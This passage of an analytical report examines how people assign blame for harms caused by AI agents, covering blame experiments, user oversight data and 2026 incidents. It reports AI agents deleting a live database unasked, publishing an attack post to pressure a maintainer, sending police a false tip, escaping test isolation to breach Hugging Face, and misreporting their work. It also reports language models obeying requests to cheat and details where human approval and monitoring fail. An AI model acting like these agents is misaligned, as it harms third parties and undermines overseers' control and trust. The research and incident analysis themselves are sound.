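Joo mainly wanted to know whether people blame an AI more if they think it has a mind. Participants rated how far the AI in each story could do things like plan, make intentional decisions and feel emotions. For each extra point on this seven-point scale, they gave the AI almost 4 percentage points more of the responsibility and the company 3 percentage points less. The programmer's share and the government's did not change significantly. This was only a correlation, and since the shares had to add up to 100%, any increase in the AI's share had to reduce the others' combined share.

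Joo ran two experiments that varied how human the AI seemed. In one, some participants read about a program that distributed Covid vaccines unfairly. Others read about the same program, but it was named Tay and described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee and had a dog. Joo concludes that seeing a mind in the AI made people more likely to blame it. The vaccine story is based on an incident at Stanford in 2020, when only 7 of more than 1,300 resident physicians were among the first to get the vaccine. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed a "very complex" algorithm, so they stood to benefit if people were willing to blame an AI.

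Nguyen, Xu and colleagues found hardly any link between blame and seeing a mind in AI. But they asked participants about the AI systems they used in daily life, not the one in the story, and two-thirds rated those systems zero on both the ability to feel pain and the ability to feel pleasure. Someone who sees no mind in a chatbot might still see one in Tay, so the two studies are compatible. Joo's is the better test of whether the way an AI is described can lead people to blame it.

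### When people may not blame the AI

In court, the assistant could not share the fault with Alice and Y because it is not a legal person. To test how people divide blame in that situation, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 people in the US to act as jurors in two of four stories. In the stories, an AI was involved in a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript or a loss of business data. The mock jurors first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI.

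Of the 190 people who passed the attention check on both stories, 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants did so in about two-fifths of the answers about the manuscript and the lost data, but in only a tenth of those about the weight-loss plan. One person gave an AI 65% of the fault because it had deleted important data without checking with anyone first. Alice's assistant also failed to check before acting.

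The researchers then told everyone that the AI could not bear any fault and asked them to divide the blame again. One person, who had first given the victim 10%, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%, moved the AI's share to the company. Another, who had started with the same shares, lowered the company's to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

How common this was depends on where the AI's share of the blame should go. If all of it should go to the company, blame "leaked" to the user or the victim in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). But this standard also counts anyone who simply scales up the other shares in proportion. Allowing for that reduces the figure to 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that people shifted blame towards users or victims, while the higher one shows how much of the AI's share a company might avoid if the law did not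 assign it to the company. Either kind of leak could be expensive for Alice and Z.

The mock jurors usually assigned at least as much fault to a party that had a duty to prevent the harm and could have done so as to one that had only contributed to it. This partly resembles Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula, which compares what people did with what they could have done instead. But even when the jurors had described two parties in the same way, they gave them shares within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time.

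### Does calling a program an agent move the blame?

Shneiderman, and later Timaite and Castelle, worried that calling programs agents would shift blame away from people. There is good evidence that wording affects blame when the subject is a person. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025) describes an experiment about a woman who reaches for a napkin and starts a fire. Readers blamed her more, and held her liable for more money, if the text said she toppled the candle than if it said the candle toppled.

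Petersen and Almor tested the effect of wording with a story about a chatbot called Dr. A.I., whose dangerous advice put several people in hospital and killed one. Half of the versions described the chatbot as an agent that "made an error", and the other half described it as something a company had designed, which generated a recommendation. The 122 students gave the chatbot almost the same average responsibility under both wordings, 50 and 49 out of 100. However, students with little experience of AI held it more responsible when the text described it as an agent.

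The results for the company are harder to interpret. In Petersen and Almor's statistical model, describing the chatbot as an agent reduced the responsibility students assigned to the company, especially among more experienced students. But the company's average rating was slightly higher with that wording (72 versus 69), so the results only weakly support the fear that companies can avoid blame by calling their chatbots agents.

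Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, found a clearer effect in a different direction. Participants read about a picture made with AI that either sold at a prestigious auction or turned out to violate copyright. When the text described the AI as an artist in its own right instead of a tool, they held the AI and the technologist who had written the learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist who used the AI less responsible. When they divided $400,000 in rewards or fines among the humans, they assigned more of it to the technologist and less to the artist. Calling the AI an agent therefore moved responsibility from its user to its maker, so in Alice's case the word might help Alice more than the model's developer.

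Carro and Lagnado's stories use strong language of this kind. In the goal-only version, the AI "figured out on its own" how to get money, "took the initiative" and decided "autonomously" to hack the bank. Carro and Lagnado never tested a version that described the same event as the output of a program whose developer had left it free to attack banks, so some of the difference between the AI's 80 and Henry's 42 may come from the wording.

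A company's wording may not have the effect it wants. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), people discussed who was responsible for manipulative behaviour by chatbots. Many named the company, though some named the model or said users should be more careful. Some felt that the company was trying to deflect blame by warning that the system might be wrong. Y's notice that users remain responsible could provoke the same reaction.

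### From stories to real cases

Participants in all these experiments judged short stories that told them what had happened. Carro and Lagnado's readers knew that the AI had chosen the crime by itself, but a court investigating Alice's case would have only a chain of thought, which might not reflect what caused the break-in. Most participants came from the UK or the US, and many belonged to online panels. Joo collected answers in early 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and people who now use AI every day might answer differently.

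Participants also did not have to pay anyone or explain themselves to the person they blamed. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues made the consequences a little more vivid by showing people how much money the victim would receive under each division of fault. Some participants learned rules under which a small change in fault can make a large difference to the payment, such as one that gives nothing to victims who are at least half at fault. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed such a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in a control group. One person raised the company's share from 10% to 51%, exactly enough to make it liable for the whole loss, reasoning that the company had promised to keep the data safe. The story contained no such promise, which is a reason to be careful with the explanations people give for their ratings.

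Participants also judged somebody else's use of an AI. Henry, the user, might have given different ratings himself, depending partly on how much control he felt he had. Joo cites earlier research in which people who made a decision together with an AI took responsibility for good outcomes but tended to blame the AI for bad ones.

Carro and Lagnado see their results as evidence against the responsibility gap, because people still held the developer responsible for what an autonomous AI did. But the gap is supposed to arise when nobody has done anything wrong, and the developer they described had either ignored its tests or done too few. A fairer test would describe a developer that had tested the AI thoroughly and a user who had no reason to expect a crime. If people still blamed the developer, philosophers who believe in the gap could reply that the blame was mistaken, as it can be when people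 blame the nearest human operator in a moral crumple zone.

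## Studies of whether users control the agents they use

A user like Henry, who gives an AI an order, may or may not feel that he brought the result about. Psychologists call this experience the sense of agency. Asking people afterwards how far they caused an event measures their judgement. To measure the feeling itself, which people may hardly notice, psychologists use an illusion about time.

### Feeling and judging that one caused something

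In 2002, Haggard and others found that people perceive a deliberate action and its clear effect as closer together in time than they are. When the movement is involuntary, the two seem further apart. Haggard named the illusion intentional binding. An experimenter can ask people to estimate the time between pressing a key and hearing a tone, and treat an underestimate as a sign that they felt they had caused the tone.

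Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, applied this method to instructions that a computer carries out. They analysed answers from 35 of the 36 people they recruited for their first online experiment. In each trial, participants pressed a key and heard a beep. A synthetic voice then said "up", "down", "left" or "right", and a square on the screen moved that way. In half of the trials, participants chose the direction with an arrow key. In the other half, they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random.

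People underestimated the time between the key press and the beep, and overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. Their estimates of the time between the beep and the voice were about right on average, so this experiment didn't clearly show that they felt they had caused the computer's own action. Whether they had chosen the direction made no difference.

The second experiment had 50 recruits, 47 of whom were included in the analysis. It left out the beep, so the voice responded directly to the key press. In a simple game, the square became a ghost that won or lost ten points depending on which way it moved. This time people underestimated the interval between the key press and the voice, by about 42 milliseconds after a statistical correction, but not the interval between the voice and the ghost's movement. As in the first experiment, choosing the direction had no effect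 on these estimates. Didion and colleagues also asked participants how far they had caused the ghost to move, and here choosing had a large effect. Participants mostly gave high ratings if they had chosen the direction and low ones if the computer had.

People seem to have felt that they caused the computer's first action but not the outcome, although they judged that they had caused the outcome when their command was specific. An earlier experiment by Pfister and others found something similar when people gave orders to other people. One person pressed a key to tell a second person to press another key. The first person showed binding for the second person's action, but neither showed it for the final result.

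The time estimates are better evidence of a difference between the intervals than of a missing feeling. People's errors depend on how long an interval is, so Didion and colleagues corrected for length before testing whether the errors differed from zero. A standard correction of this kind makes the errors average about zero over all the intervals, so if the corrected estimates are too short for one interval, they must be too long for another. They report that the uncorrected errors showed a similar pattern. The last interval also began with a spoken word instead of a key press, and people may time speech differently.

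The judgements were also correct, because the computer did choose the direction when a participant pressed the space bar. Participants kept track of who had decided what, which is different from refusing responsibility for something they did. Only the second experiment asked for judgements, so it can't show whether the points affected them.

Alice chose the class, as with an arrow key, but left the means to the assistant, as with the space bar. If the results carry over to requests like hers, she would say that she caused the booking but not the break-in. Didion and colleagues do not assume that they carry over, because nothing important depended on which way the ghost moved. They advise designers to slow users down when they give consequential instructions, so that users think about their responsibility instead of relying on a feeling that may not arise.

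### Vague instructions and cheating

A person who does not feel that she caused an outcome may find it easier to ask for a bad one. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested a related idea with money at stake. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, 597 people in the United States watched ten rolls of a die and got one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them, and the form of these instructions varied:

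| Who reported, and how | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Typed in each roll | 95% |
| A program following rules | Stated which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| A program learning from examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports, from honest to always six | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

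In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their rates of honesty were almost the same as in the first experiment.

The figure for the dial probably exaggerates the difference. Only one of the dial's seven settings, the one at the accuracy end, counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time. Someone who moved it one notch from that end towards profit counted as a partial cheat. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the totals that people or their programs reported, and their main findings held. The dial and the example sets also led to more of the most extreme cheating.

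The researchers attribute the results to deniability. A person who turns a dial towards profit can leave the lie to the program, without spelling it out as they would in a rule like "if the die shows 1, report 6". This is plausible, but the researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions and found no clear pattern in the answers. The experiment therefore shows that the interface changed what people asked for, but provides weaker evidence about why.

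Most AI agents today take written instructions, which can be as vague as a dial setting. When 390 people wrote instructions for the die task in their own words, about 25% said they had asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. Letting people be vague is therefore not enough to produce the results seen with the dial. A dial with "maximize profit" at one end also suggests cheating to people who might not have thought of it, and its designer shares responsibility for that.

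The instructions people gave to human and machine agents differed less than the agents' responses did. Human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they lost money by refusing. Four language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 95% of such requests in the die task and about 60% in a task about declaring income for tax. These models are now old, and current ones may refuse more or less often. Still, people who delegate to software should not count on it to refuse a dishonest request, as an employee might out of conscience.

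People in these experiments had plenty of control over whether the program cheated, since they could turn the dial to accuracy. The vaguer interfaces reduced their need to admit what they were asking for, so a user who gives vague instructions may still have a say in the result.

### Approving and interrupting

Laboratory tasks last minutes, and people may behave differently with a tool they use every day. Anthropic publishes records of how people use Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. By default, it used to ask for permission before each action, but users could let it approve its own actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

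Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. A turn starts with a user's message and ends when the agent stops. Users with around ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and much more experienced users interrupted about 9%. Anthropic concludes that users keep supervising as they gain experience, but shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. The news site The Decoder put more weight on how small the increase was.

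The same figures are also consistent with weaker oversight. A user who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing, so she has little reason to interrupt it. Once she turns on automatic approval, she can stop it only by interrupting, so the rate of interruptions would rise even if she were watching less closely than before. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input. People who complete 750 sessions in a few months may also have differed from other users from the start.

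In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. These reasons are mostly not about danger. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't separate these from corrections of ordinary misunderstandings.

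Users' control also depends partly on the agent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments. For example, Alice's assistant would have scored well on this measure if it had asked her about the time of the class and then broken into Z's servers without asking.

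Records from Anthropic customers who build their own agents on its models suggest that people supervise complex work less. The records showed some human involvement in 87% of actions on very simple tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. A model classified the actions and sometimes wrongly identified human involvement, so the true figures are probably lower.

### Plans and single commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to carry out an action, but reject 39% of the plans it presents for the work.

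Even a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless and useful, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. The difference between approval rates for commands and plans is more informative, because it fits other evidence about which decisions users make. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 sessions, and found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message set off about ten actions on average. Users who have said what they want can tell whether a plan would achieve it, but they may not understand a single command without seeing the actions around it.

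A user may also reject a plan only because she has changed her mind or wants to add something. The rejection shows that she read the plan, but not that she would have noticed a dangerous step in it.

Agents run many commands without asking the user. As of June 2026, nearly half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that approved certain commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off. With one decision, these users approved thousands of later actions, most of which they could not have foreseen.

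### The planted command

Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous request by having a research company hire 1,053 professional testers for what they thought was a coding study. At some point in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. The later figure could also include a larger share of testers who click without reading, because they may reach 50 requests sooner.

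Anthropic was about to replace most of these requests in its own product with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and a low score for humans supported that decision. The testers were also working in an environment set up for the study and not on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted everything. They may have assumed that the organisers would not let them do real harm. A programmer with unsaved work might read more carefully. But the testers knew that somebody was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual.

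With these figures, one can estimate how much an approval says about a command. Suppose that one command in a hundred is dangerous, and that users approve 97% of the safe ones and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. The share of approved commands that are dangerous is then

0.01 × 0.864 / (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.97) ≈ 0.009.

Human review reduced the share of dangerous commands from 1% to an estimated 0.9%. This estimate is rough because it combines data from real users and paid testers. But even if real users caught half of the dangerous commands, the share would fall only to about 0.5%.

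Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This suggests that asking users for approval often fails to prevent serious harm. It doesn't establish that manual approval is worse than the automated check, because users chose which to use and may have chosen differently for different kinds of tasks.

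### What people want to delegate

These records come from one company and mostly from programmers. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI. Each person considered nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, and said how much of each task an AI system should do if it could do the whole task. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), travel averaged 2.40 and communication 2.37, while mental health and emotional support averaged 1.51. People wanted to hand over the entire task in only 15% of their answers.

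Respondents wanted to delegate more when they trusted the AI, had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less when they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy worries made no difference once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other answers. The findings come from a single questionnaire about imagined agents, so they don't show that building trust would make people delegate more.

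People also described in their own words how the AI should do the task. Wheeler and colleagues emphasise that many wanted the AI to do much of the work while a human kept the final say. One person wanted it to find a time for an appointment but ask before confirming it. However, only 8.8% of the answers explicitly asked to review, approve or overrule what the AI did. Many people may have assumed they could do so, or may not have considered that an agent would act without asking.

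### What people regret delegating

A small study fits that second possibility. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students gave five everyday tasks to OpenClaw, the open-source agent discussed earlier in the argument about constitutive unaccountability, and watched it act. When asked to write and send an email to a professor, the agent sent it without first showing it to the student. All 20 students named this as the risky part, although most thought the email was adequate or good. On a scale from 1 to 5, their wish for the agent to ask before acting averaged 4.65 for the email and between 2.40 and 2.85 for each of the other four tasks.

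Pochampally and colleagues use the term "delegation regret" for cases where a user accepts the quality of the work but regrets that the agent went ahead. One student had told OpenClaw to send an email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for somebody to read it. This complicates the idea that an instruction settles what a user has authorised, because the student could not have authorised wording that did not exist yet.

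High stakes alone did not cause this reaction. The students were fairly relaxed when the agent picked the final version of an assignment, because they could check the choice and hand it in themselves. A sent email can't be taken back, and somebody else reads it, but the study doesn't show which of these mattered more. The email task also got the lowest success rating, 3.70 out of 5, so some of the regret may have been about quality after all.

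In Wheeler and colleagues' survey, communication was one of the areas people most wanted to delegate. Both results can be true if people are happy to have an agent write and arrange things but want to see each message before the agent sends it. Alice had thought of this in advance and told her assistant to ask before doing anything high-impact. Most people in the survey had not done this.

### What supervision costs

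Checking what an agent does takes work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts for cases in which an agent had carried out a task in a way the user did not expect. A model found 6,623 such failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 types. One user complained that the agent strayed so often that watching it took several times longer than doing the task without it.

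Some of these failures undermine the user's approval. In 11.5% of the cases, the agent departed from the expected course of the work, for example by not following the plan the user had approved. In another 10.3%, it misreported what it had done, for example by claiming to have updated a file it had not touched. A user who approves a good plan and reads a reassuring report may therefore not know that the plan wasn't carried out. The percentages are shares of complaints, mostly about coding tools, and don't show how often agents fail.

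Mittal and colleagues then showed descriptions of the failures to 73 experienced users. The users expected the failures they rated most serious, such as an agent getting around a security control, to be the hardest to notice. They were giving their opinions and were not tested on whether they noticed failures. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who only thought it plausible, but this may be because people can't report failures they missed.

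People also forget failures, and only 36 of the 73 could recall a specific one before seeing any descriptions. Of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology, 13 found it familiar, but nobody had mentioned it unprompted. A survey that only asks users whether their agents have ever got out of control will probably produce too low a figure.

The remedies users described often meant more work for them. One user discarded the agent's changes, redid the repair by hand and began reading every change instead of trusting the agent's summary. Others rewrote their instructions or restricted what the agent could do. The user who redid the repair called the failure only slightly serious and was still willing to delegate, so severity ratings may leave out much of this extra work.

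*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives limited support to having a person watch the agent continuously. It studied agents that operate websites with manipulative designs, such as a checkbox worded so that people agree to advertising by mistake. The agents often failed to recognise these tricks, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. When a person watched and could take over, the pair avoided more of the tricks than the agent did alone. But the person's attention narrowed, their mental effort increased, and some of the tricks still worked.

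### Whether an approval click is evidence of control

A click on "approve" shows that the agent stopped and that the user could have refused but didn't, which makes her one of the causes of what followed. She is to blame for it only if she also knew, or could have found out, what she was approving. The test with the planted command suggests that most people who click don't know what they are approving, even when the danger is written in front of them.

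Whether a user could have known what she was approving depends on the request. If an assistant asks for the first time that evening whether it may break into another company's server, an ordinary customer can understand the question and has good reason to read it. If it asks for the sixtieth time whether it may run a line of code, she may not understand the code, and refusing could mean losing the work she wanted done. If she approves, the record of her click is the same in both cases. A court or an investigator would learn more from how many requests came before that one, how long she looked at it, whether she ever refused one, and whether the agent then did what it had described.

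A user can have control over an agent without approving each of its actions. If she lets it work without asking, but only on a copy of her files, she may have more control over the damage than someone who approves every command on the originals. Anthropic argues on similar grounds that rules should not require a human to approve every action, and that what matters is whether people can step in. This is reasonable, but people can do so only if they notice that something is going wrong, and the most serious failures may be the hardest to notice.

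These figures also affect how much to blame Y. In the invented numbers for the class booking, stopping for approval reduced the chance of a break-in from 10% to 1%, so Y's blameworthiness for leaving out that step was 0.081. If customers refused only 13.6% of such requests, the chance would fall to about 8.6%, and Y's score for this omission would be (0.10 − 0.0864) × 0.9, or about 0.012. The lower score does not excuse Y, because the formula uses the best available alternative, and Y could have blocked the assistant from every site it did not need.

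An approval step would have worked well that night because Alice was asleep and the assistant would have had to wait for her to click. Y could not have relied on it with a customer who was awake and used to saying yes. A company that knows its customers seldom catch dangerous requests can still ask them to approve each request, but it can't fairly treat their clicks as proof that they were in control.

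## What incidents show about tracing an agent's action to a person

Experimenters know who gave an agent its instructions. After a real accident, someone has to trace the damage back to the people behind it, often with incomplete records. Four incidents in 2026 differed in how far the damage could be traced and who could trace it.

### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, it was using Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. The agent had a routine task in the staging environment, which programmers use for testing.

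The AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes an AI coding agent that came across a mismatched login credential and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume without asking a person. The volume held a company's live data, and a single command destroyed the database and its backups in nine seconds.

Several parties could have prevented the deletion. Cursor could have made its agent wait for approval, and Anthropic could have trained the model to be more careful with deletions. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the live data. PocketOS had left an access token within the agent's reach without realising how much the token allowed,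 according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”*. PocketOS therefore had control but lacked the relevant knowledge.

The founder, Jer Crane, told the story the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He blamed Cursor's agent, Railway's API, and an industry that markets safety faster than it delivers it. He put more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision, and pointed out that Railway had been encouraging customers to use coding agents. His complaint is reasonable, although he also had a motive to play down the role of his own firm's token. Railway's chief executive helped restore the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

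The agent wrote the "confession" in Crane's title. The Verge advised caution because part of the story rests on the chatbot's account of itself. Such an account may be even weaker evidence than the chain of thought in Alice's case, since the model wrote it after the event.

### The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent attacked Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent's operator later said that the task was to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software without human help.

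The agent, using the name MJ Rathbun, submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, recounts that Shambaugh closed the submission and that the agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him. In a post of the same title on his blog, The Shamblog, Shambaugh described the attack as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code.

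The operator was best placed to stop the agent but left it running for six days after the post appeared. According to a copy of Shambaugh's later account on Longterm Wiki, the agent had its own accounts and ran on a separate virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator also switched between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. These arrangements protected the operator much better than they protected anyone else and made it harder for any developer to notice a problem.

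At first, Shambaugh could blame only an agent "of unknown ownership". The operator came forward in mid-February, still anonymously. The Decoder reports that the operator apologized to Shambaugh and claimed not to have commissioned the post or read it before publication. Even if this is true, it covers only the time before publication, and Shambaugh notes that the operator did not explain the six days that followed. In Bovens's terms, the operator gave a partial explanation but avoided consequences, because nobody can impose them on an unknown person.

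### The false tip in Philadelphia

In July 2026, Anthropic ran an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. Anthropic acknowledged that they did not prohibit submitting forms, in a report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

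One of the pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Late on July 18, Claude used the form to send a message posing as a witness who remembered someone "matching the description" near the scene. The page did not describe a suspect. Claude left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic developed the model, set up the test and gave the instructions, so no other firm shared control over what the model did. It could have prevented the model from sending a tip through the police website by forbidding it to submit forms or by using offline copies of the pages. The website treated the tip as spam, and investigators never received it.

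The police blamed Anthropic, said it had to strengthen its safeguards, and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Anthropic told the police it had discovered the tip on September 28, and they first heard of it on October 7 (Anthropic's report gives October 8). Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to report it. It attributed the nine days to its technical review. The 72 days are harder to excuse, because the company could have checked its record of the test at any time.

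Anthropic replied that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and that it was not trying to mislead anyone. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, Claude did not intend to deceive the police if it would have written the same text on a form that went to no one. Anthropic could test this with a dummy form.

Anthropic attributed most of the incidents in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot finish a task. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes another case that fits this explanation, in which a model lost access to its practice copy of a government form and submitted the real one. Persistence explains the false tip to Philadelphia police less well, because no restriction was blocking Claude. In PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police reveals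 how digital agents*, a law professor gives a better explanation, which is that the model treated its list of forbidden actions as complete. A human worker with the same list would have known not to invent a witness. Nobody can write a complete list, so part of the fault lies in relying on one.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest of the four incidents also began with a test, ExploitGym, which OpenAI used to measure how well several models could exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent had to attack a particular program and retrieve a hidden answer. For the test, OpenAI switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, because they would have hidden what the models could do.

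OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test in which AI agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The agents got around both limits, exchanged messages and began looking for answers on other companies' systems. Over several days in July, they broke into servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed. They carried on because they had misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test, and their score did not improve.

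OpenAI had several chances to stop them. In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was exchanging messages and that there had been some forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring the models' chains of thought but did not use it on these tests. It estimates that its monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be too optimistic, because the estimate assumes the monitoring in place in August, after OpenAI had studied what went wrong.

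OpenAI says "no human directed" the agents' actions, but people could still bear a good deal of responsibility for them. People chose a test of 898 tasks, including 198 that none of their models had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among those 198. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour.

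When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, it did not know which model was behind it, CyberScoop reports. It had gone to law enforcement but could not yet say who was responsible. OpenAI acknowledged on July 21 that its models were responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as seeing "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, which leaves open whether the company had been careless. Executives at other companies demanded a fuller explanation, and OpenAI's president avoided journalists' questions about the incident, according to Fortune (2026). A month later, OpenAI wrote that the incident "should never have occurred". A safety group has since sued OpenAI.

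### Who could make the connection

Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 records of the attack, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), but the records did not identify the company running the agents. The Philadelphia police had an unsigned message in their spam. In both cases, the developer made the connection from its own records. Shambaugh learned about the operator's role because the operator chose to describe it. Only Crane could trace the damage immediately, because his own company's agent had caused it.

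So in three of the four cases, the injured party depended on people who might be blamed. Those people also decide what to release, which makes the records weaker evidence. An official at the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, welcomed Anthropic's disclosure but said outsiders need to verify such accounts. OpenAI did let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate its models' behaviour separately.

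Identifying an agent's owner may not establish whose instructions the agent followed. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email, file storage and accounts on the chat service Discord. Each agent had an owner, but other people could also write to it, and some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them. In one case, a researcher adopted the same Discord display name as an agent's owner. The agent detected the deception in a channel where it had already identified the owner, but not in a new private channel, where it followed the researcher's instructions to delete its own files.

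The researchers could reconstruct this because they knew who was using each account and could inspect the agents' computers. Someone who had only the agent's version of events would have concluded that the owner gave the order. The agents' reports of results were also unreliable. One agent said it had deleted a secret at a non-owner's request, but it had disabled its own email setup, and the message was still on the provider's server. Even with complete records, people could disagree about whether to blame the person who asked, the owner who left the agent open to strangers, or the makers of the software.

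The Hugging Face incident raised the same problem, but with no people giving orders. One agent hesitated because it recognised that the attack went beyond its task. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. No person with authority had approved anything, but someone reading a log could easily think otherwise.

### "Rogue", "unintended" and "misconfigured"

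The wording of these accounts often assigns responsibility before the evidence supports it. The headline of Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, makes the model the wrongdoer. The article also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying, "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." His sentence names no wrongdoer, although "we" places the event inside the company. A news story about PocketOS, the AI Incident Database's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), likewise has "goes rogue" in its headline but quotes Crane on "systemic failures", a phrase that points to the companies.

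| Wording | Responsibility it suggests | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Rogue" | The agent broke free of its owner's control | Did the owner ever have enough control? |
| "Unintended action" | Nobody wanted the result | Should somebody have expected it? |
| "Misconfigured" | Whoever set up the system made a mistake | Why did the agent use the opening? |
| "Reckless" | The agent ignored a risk | Who trained it to act that way? |
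| "Fraudulent" | Somebody meant to deceive | Who? |

Anthropic's descriptions of some earlier incidents, in which Claude models attacked real organisations' systems during tests, show how wording can change who appears responsible. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* quotes the company's explanation that a "misconfiguration" had connected the models to the internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation. An outside partner had built the tests, so this explanation puts much of the responsibility on engineers. In a later assessment, Anthropic also found "biased reasoning", because Claude tended to disregard evidence that it was on the real internet, and "recklessness" in pursuing its task. These terms describe the model's behaviour, which puts responsibility on the developer that trained it. Both explanations can be correct, because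 internet access made the attacks possible but did not force the models to carry them out.

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI says it had tested its environment and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in other software. Engadget's *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* attributes all the recent escapes, including OpenAI's, to misconfigured test environments, which is too simple an explanation for this case.

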